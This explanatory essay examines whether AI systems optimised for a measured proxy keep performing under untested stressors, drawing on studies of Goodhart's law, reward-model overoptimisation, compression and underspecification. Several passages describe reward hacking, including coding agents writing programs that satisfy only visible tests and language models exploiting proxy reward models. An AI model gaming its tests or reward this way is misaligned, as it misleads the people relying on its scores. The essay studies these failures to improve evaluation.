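# Do AI systems optimised for a measured proxy hold up under stresses they were never tested on?

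## What proxies, stressors and held-out tests are

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can rarely measure directly what they want a system to do. Instead, they train the system on a score that stands in for it, compare candidate systems on a similar score, and usually release one that does well. Most of these scores come from conditions much like those of training, but users then use the system in different conditions. For example, a hospital buys another scanner, a customer words a request in an odd way, or a website that a software agent depends on stops responding. Whether a high score carries over to such conditions is an empirical question, and schools, car makers and banks faced versions of it long before AI developers did.

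### Targets, proxies and optimisation pressure

The *target* is what the designers or users want from a system, which they usually cannot measure in full. The *proxy* is a measurable quantity that training or selection pushes up in the target's place. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training or selection pushes up the proxy. Training for more steps increases the pressure, as does picking the best of a thousand candidates rather than the best of ten.

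A school district, for example, wants children to learn mathematics, so each spring it gives them a standardised test and publishes every school's median score. Learning mathematics is the target, and the test score is the proxy. Publishing the scores puts pressure on teachers and principals to raise them by whatever works, which includes good teaching but also drill on the kinds of question the test uses.

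For a machine-learning model that recognises skin cancer, the target is to tell from a lesion's appearance whether it is malignant. The proxy is the share of labelled photographs that the model classifies correctly, which training increases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a real model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions that they already judged to be cancerous, so the ink predicted the label and using it raised the proxy. Using the ink did not help with the target, because a model meant to help with diagnosis receives the picture before any doctor has marked the skin.

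The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. It holds that a statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control something. Later writers have applied the law well beyond monetary policy, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that its meaning may have become ambiguous in the process. In that paper's version, optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and the importance of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. One of its examples is a teacher who changes the grades, which raises the measure although no pupil has learned anything. AI researchers use the term *reward hacking* when a system raises its proxy in a way that does not serve the target.

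### The standard test

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. The training procedure feeds it examples, compares its answers with the correct ones, shifts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A model with enough adjustable values can memorise its examples, which makes its score on them a poor guide to how it will do on anything else. Developers therefore set aside a random *held-out test set* of examples before training and score the finished model on it. This is the *standard test*, an evaluation on new cases from the same source as the training cases.

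The standard test relies on training and test cases coming from the same source. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that if both sets are drawn independently from one distribution, every correlation that held in training will reappear in the test with the same characteristics. For this reason, the score is a reasonable estimate of performance on future cases from that source, but the test cannot distinguish a model that uses the right evidence from one that relies on a coincidence in the source. If a clinic sets aside a fifth of its lesion photographs for testing, the ink appears in that fifth as well, and a model that relies on the ink passes.

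A *stressor* is a changed condition under which the system should still work, such as a moved camera, a reworded instruction or a failing tool. A *stress test* applies a stressor to check one stated expectation about the system's behaviour, a definition close to that of D'Amour and colleagues. Many stressors cause a *distribution shift*, a difference between the mix of cases a system trained on and the mix it meets later. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives examples including noisier or lower-resolution images and inputs from a malicious user trying to fool the system.

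Fresh cases alone are not a stressor. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) checked scores on a school test against both a fresh set of similar questions and a different test. They studied third-grade pupils in a large, high-poverty urban district in the United States, which published its schools' results on a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers called Test B. A few weeks after the district's own testing, they gave 136 pupils a parallel form of the mathematics test, with different questions built to the same plan. The median score went from 4.9 to 4.8 in grade equivalents, where one unit is a school year and a tenth is an academic month. Other pupils took Test C, a conventional multiple-choice test that the district had used until 1986. Their median in mathematics was 4.5 on Test B and 3.8 on Test C, a loss of seven academic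 months, and they fell from the 67th national percentile to the 51st.

Pupils had no stake in either of the researchers' tests, so if low motivation explained the gap, scores should have dropped on the parallel form too. Differences in content between Tests B and C may still account for part of the gap. Mathematics scores over time also support the main result. The median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986, when that test counted, and about 3.8 in 1990, when it no longer did. The reading results were less clear. The pupils who took both tests in 1990 had a median of 3.4 on each, though the schools' reading scores on Test C had also slipped since 1986. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, later found a similar pattern in Chicago, where scores rose sharply on the test that carried consequences without comparable gains on a state exam that did not.

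In these terms, the parallel form was a standard test and Test C was a mild stressor. The same distinction applies to current AI systems, whose training data are so broad that "new" can mean several things. Sculley and colleagues argue that evaluations of generative AI should use only tasks that are not closely related to anything the model has encountered before. This rule is stricter about which tasks to use, but an evaluator could follow it and still pose every task under ordinary conditions. The 2026 analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore says that an evaluation should distinguish between familiar patterns, genuinely held-out examples and changes in operating conditions.

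### Three senses of "held out"

Researchers who call a stressor held out may mean that it was absent from training, that it was absent from the evaluations used to choose the system, or that the designers did not know about it. A stressor can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

Absence from training is the most basic requirement, and it is harder to establish than it looks. Developers often start from a network already trained on a large general collection, which counts as training too. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, examined image classifiers that start from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On a collection of household and office objects in four visual styles, they retrained either the whole network or only its last layer, then tested it on a style left out of the retraining. Retraining only the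 last layer, which relies more on what the network learned from ImageNet, gave the better average accuracy, 67.9% against 65.5%. In another collection, when the unseen style was a sketch, which looks little like a photograph, retraining only the last layer did far worse than full retraining (45.9% against 77.1%). The supposedly unseen photographs were therefore probably not very new to the network. This is a form of *leakage*, in which information about a test enters the training, design or choice of the systems it is meant to judge.

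A stressor can also be absent from training and still influence which system the developers pick. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this can matter. They trained image classifiers on pictures collected under several conditions, called domains, and tested them on a domain excluded from training. For each training method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and compared rules for choosing the best model. One rule was to keep the model with the highest accuracy on set-aside pictures from the training domains. Another, which they call oracle selection, used accuracy on pictures from the test domain itself.

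The largest difference appeared on Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits in which the link between colour and correct label changes from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimization, which tries to learn only the links that hold in every domain, averaged 51.8% accuracy when the researchers chose its settings on the training domains and 70.2% when they chose them on the test domain. No model was trained on the test domain in either case, so the extra 18 points came from how the settings were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept choosing settings on the test domain, known as oracle selection, as a valid way to benchmark.

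The effect is usually much smaller than that. Across their seven datasets, oracle selection added about two points on average. Yu and colleagues measured gains of 0.07 to 1.26 points on two larger image collections, and those gains shrank by 35% to 79% when one chosen model had to serve three test domains. Colored MNIST is an artificial case in which the stressor breaks exactly the correlation that a model is likely to use. Selection plausibly matters most in such cases, which are also where a stress test can reveal the most.

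*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes one remedy, in which researchers reserve one environment solely for choosing among models and run the final test in another. Both environments are held out of training, but only the final test environment is also held out of selection.

A stricter requirement is that the designers did not know about the stressor either. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are new to both the system and its developer. The difference matters because developers can prepare a system for a stressor without running the test. If they know that an evaluator will rotate handwritten digits, they can rotate their training images or choose a design that is insensitive to rotation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out rotating the training images on their own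 rotated-digit test for this reason. Outside a benchmark, preparing for a known hazard is good engineering, but a good score on that hazard afterwards gives little information about hazards that nobody foresaw.

From here on, a *held-out stressor* is one that appeared neither in training nor in any evaluation that guided the design or choice of the system. The designers may know that such a stressor exists, and evaluators should report separately whether they do.

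### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse has two models that classify photographs of parcels as damaged or undamaged, and both score 95% on the standard test. An engineer then moves the camera, a change absent from the training photographs and all earlier evaluations, and scores both models again.

| Invented model | Standard test | Camera moved | Absolute drop | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
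| A | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 90 / 95 = 0.95 |
| B | 95% | 50% | 45 points | 50 / 95 = 0.53 |

The *retention ratio* is the score under the stressor divided by the standard score. Model A keeps 95% of its performance and model B keeps 53%, although their standard scores are equal. If the same training procedure could have produced either model, that procedure is *underspecified*, meaning it can return many models with equal standard scores but different behaviour.

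Neither column on the right is enough by itself. A third model that fell from 60% to 57% would also have a retention ratio of 0.95, but it would be worse than model A in both conditions. The ratio also includes points a model could get by guessing. If half the parcels are damaged, a coin toss scores 50%. Above that level, model A retains 40 of its 45 points, or 0.89, and model B retains none, despite its ratio of 0.53.

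If the warehouse now buys model A because of its 90% score, the moved-camera test has become part of the selection. With two candidates and a gap this wide, that hardly affects the estimate. With several hundred candidates, some of the winner's score would probably come from luck or a peculiar fit with that one camera position, and the engineer would need another stressor to find out how much.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that medical AI models with similar leaderboard scores behaved differently when the researchers removed one type of input, changed the format of questions, altered the wrong answer choices or substituted images. Its robustness score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average of five stress tests. An average is convenient for ranking models but can hide a failure on one test, since a model that scored 1 on four tests and 0 on the fifth would still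 average 0.8.

People who rely on a system like model A or model B need to know whether its performance holds up under stressors that were absent from its training and selection, and how much it drops if not. Testing this means deciding what to change, what result to expect, and how to keep the test from developers until they have finished the system. Another question is whether regulators or buyers should require such a test before a system goes into use. Crash testers took a similar step when they began checking the passenger's side of cars after makers had prepared for a test on the driver's side.

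## How optimising a proxy erodes what it leaves out

A proxy leaves out many things that people want from a system, usually including performance under untested conditions. Optimising the proxy further can improve those things, leave them unchanged or make them worse. Simple mathematical models show which outcome to expect under given assumptions, and experiments on language models have measured some of the losses.

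### The incomplete-proxy theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who relies on a machine to improve the world. The person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all keep rising together. The proxy counts only some of them. The machine raises the proxy step by step towards the highest value that resources allow, and the proxy is its only link to what the person wants.

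Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. They include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because these are easier to measure than community well-being. As the system optimises the proxy, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also leads to a loss eventually.

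The main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives total value below any chosen level. The first is that, for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or lowers total value below u. This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less, or uses more resources, than the last. The second condition is that some attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough to bring total value below any chosen level. Without the first condition, the result is not guaranteed, because a machine can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while total value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

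Suppose a team has ten weeks to improve a route planner. It spends *a* weeks on ordinary traffic and *b* weeks on flooded streets, so *a* + *b* = 10. The true value of the work is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra week on a task adds less than the week before. The team tests the planner only on ordinary traffic, so the proxy is ln *a*.

| Weeks on ordinary traffic (a) | Weeks on flooded streets (b) | Proxy: ln a | True value: ln a + ln b |
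|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

The proxy rises in every row. True value also rises up to the even split, because the one week that the team initially spends on ordinary traffic is too little. After that, true value falls, and the last step lowers it by 2.2 while adding less than 0.1 to the proxy.

The example meets the theorem's conditions if ln a and ln b count as the two attributes, since ln b falls without limit as b approaches zero. Small changes would prevent the collapse. If a rule reserved one week for flooded streets, the team would stop at a split of nine weeks and one, with a true value of 2.20. If true value were a + b, every split would have a true value of 10, so optimising the narrow proxy would not lower it.

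The model also assumes that every attribute uses up resources. But in real systems, one improvement can sometimes help in both tested and untested conditions, as when an accurate street map improves routes in ordinary traffic and in a flood. The theorem applies most directly where an untested quality competes with the tested ones for training time, model capacity or money. That quality may be protection against a rare hazard. For example, a forest laid out to contain the usual fires can burn down in an unusual one.

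Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The machine could leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in a well-chosen proxy is also a gain in true value. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Alternatively, the person could replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. With nine weeks spent on ordinary traffic and one on flooded streets, a little extra time is worth nine times as much on flooded streets, so the person would switch the proxy to ln b.

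Regularly replacing the proxy guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough between updates and does not prevent the person from changing the proxy. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible outcome. The person still has to know which attributes have fallen behind, and a stress test is one way to find out.

### Workers who answer for one of several tasks

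Economists had already studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, credit Holmström and Milgrom with proving in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. For example, a mechanic paid per repaired car has a reason to rush the safety checks that nobody counts.

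Wang and Huang apply this result to AI systems. In their model, a system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the system's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designer's true priorities. A dimension that the evaluation leaves out keeps only 1 − λ of its true weight, while a covered dimension also gets weight from the evaluation. The system therefore puts no more effort into the omitted dimensions than the designer would choose, and usually less.

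The resulting loss can be small. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, the output of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the evaluation covers only one of them, and λ = 0.5. If the covered task has its true weight in the evaluation, the system spends 80% of its effort on that task and 20% on the other. An even split would be best, and total output is about 5% below that maximum.

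This loss is relative to the best use of the same effort, so an unmeasured quality need not decline from one system to the next. A more capable successor with a larger budget may put more effort into everything. The multitask result is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem in this respect, but it holds even if nobody pushes the proxy to an extreme.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, because each pair of interacting tools adds something that can go wrong. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions of quality (10 tools plus 45 pairs) and 20 tools give at least 210. If developers cover 40 dimensions for the smaller system and double their effort to cover 80 for the larger one, coverage still falls from 73% to 38%. How fast it falls in practice is uncertain, because one test of a complete task can exercise many pairs at once.

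### Four ways in which a proxy and its target come apart

In both models, losses come from competition for resources, but a proxy can also mislead without it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The *regressional* effect comes from noise. If a proxy equals the target plus a random error, selecting the highest proxy scores also selects for large favourable errors. Suppose true quality and error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. Candidates who score two points above average are then, on average, only one point better than average, and those who score four points above are two points better. Tougher selection still helps, but average quality rises only half as much as the score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

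The *extremal* effect occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. People may have learned a simplified relationship that was accurate only over the range they had observed, or the relationship itself may change at the extremes. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an anemometer that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage as they did in ordinary weather. Under this effect, more optimisation can make the target worse. Optimisation can also take a system into unfamiliar conditions without any change in the world around it.

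*Causal* effects arise when someone acts on the proxy, or on something linked to it, and changes its relationship to the goal. For example, if a teacher trains general test-taking skills, pupils' scores on two tests may become less closely related. *Adversarial* effects involve other agents with their own goals. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras for the reward. Coding agents that write programs to satisfy only the visible tests raise similar problems.

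### When more optimisation helps, stalls or does harm

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that whether more optimisation harms the target depends heavily on how often the proxy makes very large errors. They model the proxy as the true goal plus an error, keep only the candidates with the highest proxy scores, and examine how well these candidates meet the true goal as the selection becomes stricter.

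The answer depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Very large values are much rarer under a normal distribution, which has thin tails, than under a power law, which has heavy tails. A candidate with an exceptional proxy score may have exceptional quality, an exceptional error or some of both. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest scores will mostly reflect errors.

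*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) later extended this work to errors that depend on the goal. The first four rows below assume that error and goal are independent, and the last row comes from the later paper.

| True goal | Error in the proxy | Average goal among selected candidates as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
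| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | Keeps rising, and the proxy becomes a better guide |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls to the average with no selection |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, and larger when the goal is low | Falls towards its minimum |

In the third row, where the errors are small, the average levels off close to the best possible value, and further optimisation is wasted but harmless. In the fourth row, large errors can eventually produce a top score by themselves. Quality then hardly affects who gets selected, and the strictest selection does no better than picking at random.

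When errors have heavy tails, a strong correlation between proxy and goal may not make strict selection safe. As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. Selecting one model from several hundred is much stricter than any of these cutoffs.

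El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender that changes its user's preferences over time. The proxy underestimated how strongly past content would affect the user, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They caution that this simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that the version with the highest proxy score can do very badly on the goal, even when the proxy and the goal are well correlated.

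Majka and El-Mhamdi found that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising the goal even if the two are dependent. Dependence matters much more when errors have heavy tails. In their example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so selecting for a high proxy selects for a low goal. The goal also falls faster when the error has a somewhat lighter tail, contrary to what the earlier results would suggest. An evaluator would therefore need to know where large errors occur as well as how often.

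Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from these results, in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, that harm is the plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves free. They add that developers should limit optimisation on principle, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The second argument has more support than the first. Without measurements of the relevant tails, nobody can rule out harm or show that it is the usual outcome.

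### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of a turning point come from an experiment in which the researchers could score the target directly. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy. Measuring the target means asking people again, which is expensive at the scale needed to trace a curve.

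In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable values), whose score they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these judgements to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

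They applied the pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, they had the language model generate n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the model itself to produce high-scoring answers more often. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the model's answers from where they started. Their distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gain in gold reward, R, followed these formulas:

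- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In each formula, α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β describes how strongly the losses build up. Their values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Distance grows slowly with the number of answers, from about 2.4 at n = 1,000 to about 3.2 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing than if they had chosen the formula after seeing those results.

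Larger proxy reward models reached higher gold rewards and lost less to over-optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, but the researchers compared only two sizes. They also tested a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model. In their setting, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the original model.

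Gao and colleagues connect the curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's types. With normally distributed noise, regressional effects alone would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but never fall. They attribute most of the fall to extremal effects, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length stops helping.

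A developer who used the proxy to score answers to fresh prompts would miss this loss, because it appears only under a measure closer to the target. Since the loss appears on ordinary prompts, the experiment measures the effect of optimisation pressure, not how a system copes with changed conditions.

The gold reward is also only a stand-in for human judgement. Two reward models with a similar design may share mistakes that people would not make, so the size of the effect could differ with human judges. The experiment leaves out the gap between the answers people choose and what they want.

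Later work broadly supports the pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as consistent across training methods and model sizes, and reports that it can begin during the first pass through the training data. It also reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains from each round. Gao and colleagues had predicted similar diminishing gains. In their formula, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

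*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists other approaches researchers have tried, including estimating the reward model's uncertainty and merging several models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations already measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons separately from the performance of a system trained with it. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers may be inaccurate on the answers that optimisation finds.

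### Compressed networks that keep their accuracy

Compressing a model can also change it in ways that its benchmark accuracy does not show. Large language models are expensive to run, so engineers often shrink them after training. *Quantisation* stores the model's numbers with less precision, and *pruning* removes some of them. Engineers usually want the smaller model to behave like the original, and they often compare the two models' accuracy on standard benchmarks as a proxy for similar behaviour.

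*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared original and compressed models answer by answer and counted "flips", answers that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Across six quantisation methods and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. One 8-bit method had negligible flips, so compression does not inevitably cause hidden changes.

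Many answers can change without much effect on accuracy, even though one would expect a random disturbance to spoil more correct answers than it repairs. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to its first and second choices. The gap tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often than right ones, and some of the changed answers happen to be correct.

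In their measurements of one model with 70 billion parameters, 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of the model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones on a broad multiple-choice test with four options per question. At these rates, a model that originally answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly would lose 30 correct answers, and 53 of its 400 wrong answers would change. If a third of those 53 became correct, it would gain about 18. Accuracy would fall only from 60.0% to 58.8%, although 48 answers would have switched between right and wrong and another 35 would have changed from one wrong option to another.

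Quantisation flipped 2–4% of answers to relatively easy trivia questions but 12–30% of answers to multi-step mathematical word problems. Larger models generally had fewer flips. Pruning also caused flips, and their number rose steadily as more of the model was removed, even though accuracy on the multiple-choice test barely changed.

Many flips occur where the original model was nearly undecided, and some correct a mistake, so a flip is not necessarily a loss. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that measuring accuracy may be enough if the model's use will closely match the benchmark. But they also tested longer, open-ended conversations, judged by GPT-4, and report that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. That result is better evidence of harm than the flips are, although it relies on another AI model's judgement and only 80 questions.

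Flips also matter to anyone who has checked how the original model handles particular cases. A hospital or bank that approved a model after reviewing its answers cannot assume that the compressed version will give the same ones, even if average accuracy stays the same.

More recent work extends the concern to social bias. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study by Hua and colleagues of 50 quantised models on 13 bias benchmarks, in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased after compression. Responses the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. These changes can go in either direction, so the average bias score can stay steady while the model starts treating particular people differently.

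## What a standard test score says about performance under stress

Like compression, repeating a training procedure can produce a model with almost the same standard score but different behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much this matters when conditions change, because in other experiments models with higher standard scores usually did better under changed conditions too.

### Why several models can fit the same data

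D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a simple model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately.

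Suppose cases grow at a rate of 0.3 per day. Early in an epidemic, this rate is roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 fits the counts (0.5 − 0.2), and so does a β of 0.35 with a D of 20 (0.35 − 0.05). Both versions would fit further counts from the same early weeks equally well, but their forecasts diverge once fewer people are left to infect. At the peak, about 23% of the population is infected in the first version and about 58% in the second. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the version that the fitting procedure produced depended on its starting value of D.

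Large neural networks often have more adjustable values than training examples, so their data also leave much of the model undetermined. Training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. A number called the *random seed* sets both, and changing it produces a different model from the same recipe.

### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues used this to test for underspecification. They trained a group of models that differed only in small, arbitrary choices such as the random seed, confirmed that their standard test scores were nearly equal, and compared their scores under stress. If the stress scores vary widely, the training procedure does not determine the relevant behaviour.

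The image recognition experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common baseline network, trained on ImageNet, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection, each fine-tuned on ImageNet. The stress tests were ImageNet pictures with severe artificial damage and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

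| Test | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated pictures, the ResNet-50 scores varied about 24 times as much as on the standard test. If they follow a bell curve, roughly 95% of such models would score between 14.9% and 24.5%, or retention ratios between 0.20 and 0.32. The standard score was little help in finding the better models, because within each group its correlation with accuracy on damaged pictures was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It predicted accuracy on ObjectNet somewhat better, at least for BiT, where the rank correlation was 0.47.

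Individual answers differed more than the averages suggest. Two ResNet-50 models gave different answers 25% of the time on standard pictures of the kinds of object found in ObjectNet, and 51% of the time on ObjectNet itself. For BiT, the figures were 9% and 25%.

But the seed does not explain most of the lost accuracy. The average ResNet-50 model fell by 56 points on pixelated images, so even models with favourable seeds did poorly on them. On the brightness test and ObjectNet, the choice of seed usually changed the overall score by well under a point.

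D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more between copies on pictures from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Some extra variation was likely because the new camera supplied only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical comparison that allowed for this difference still favoured a real effect (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave similarly reliable risk estimates on the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed on the new one. A clinic that set its referral threshold using the old cameras could therefore refer different patients on the new one depending on which copy it had received.

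D'Amour and colleagues have weaker evidence on skin conditions, and they describe these results as exploratory. Ten copies of a classifier varied more within some skin types than they did overall. Sampling noise was unlikely to explain the variation for one skin type, which had 798 cases (p = 0.03), but it could explain the variation in the other three groups they checked.

D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a text-processing network, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The 100 models had standard accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which grammar and context settle the answer, but a model could instead rely on the gender usually associated with a profession. They compared each model's gender associations with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost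 no relationship to standard accuracy, so a model did not need strong stereotypes to do the task well. The correlation depended on the random seed used in the original training as well as the one used in fine-tuning, so a developer who downloads a trained network may inherit a tendency to stereotype.

### When identically trained models fail alike

The skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink failed for a different reason. The doctors who drew the marks may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case a model needed the ink to get the best possible standard score. Retraining with another seed would probably have produced a model that also used the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a *structural* failure, because using the wrong feature improves a model's fit to the training data. With underspecification, a model can behave well and still get a top standard score.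 Some of the top-scoring models may already do so, but the standard test cannot identify them.

Training several copies of a model with different random seeds helps to tell whether a failure comes from the training data or from an underspecified training procedure. If all the copies fail in much the same way, the training data may be at fault, although the stressor may also make the task harder, as heavy pixelation does by removing detail. If the copies differ widely, the procedure is underspecified. Both can happen together, as with the pixelated pictures, which produced a large loss across all the copies as well as a spread between them.

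Structural failures and underspecification also have different remedies. Correcting a structural failure means changing the data or accepting a lower score on the old standard test. To correct underspecification, the developer can add a requirement that selects among models that score equally well on that test, and this need not lower the score.

A model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records offers some support for this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions on data from 703,782 patients, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. On the standard test, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point scale that reflects both how many cases a model catches and how many of its alarms are correct. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between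 versions, so the versions relied to different degrees on when and how staff ordered tests. These ordering patterns can vary between hospitals. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day matched the original standard score.

### Evidence that higher scores carry over

The standard test looks better in experiments on models of very different quality. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and similar labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

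The ranking of the models hardly changed, however. On ImageNet, a straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

According to this formula, a model that scores 70% on the original test scores about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% scores about 68.6%. A 10-point improvement on the old test therefore corresponds to an improvement of 11.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so the same improvement corresponds to 16.9 points.

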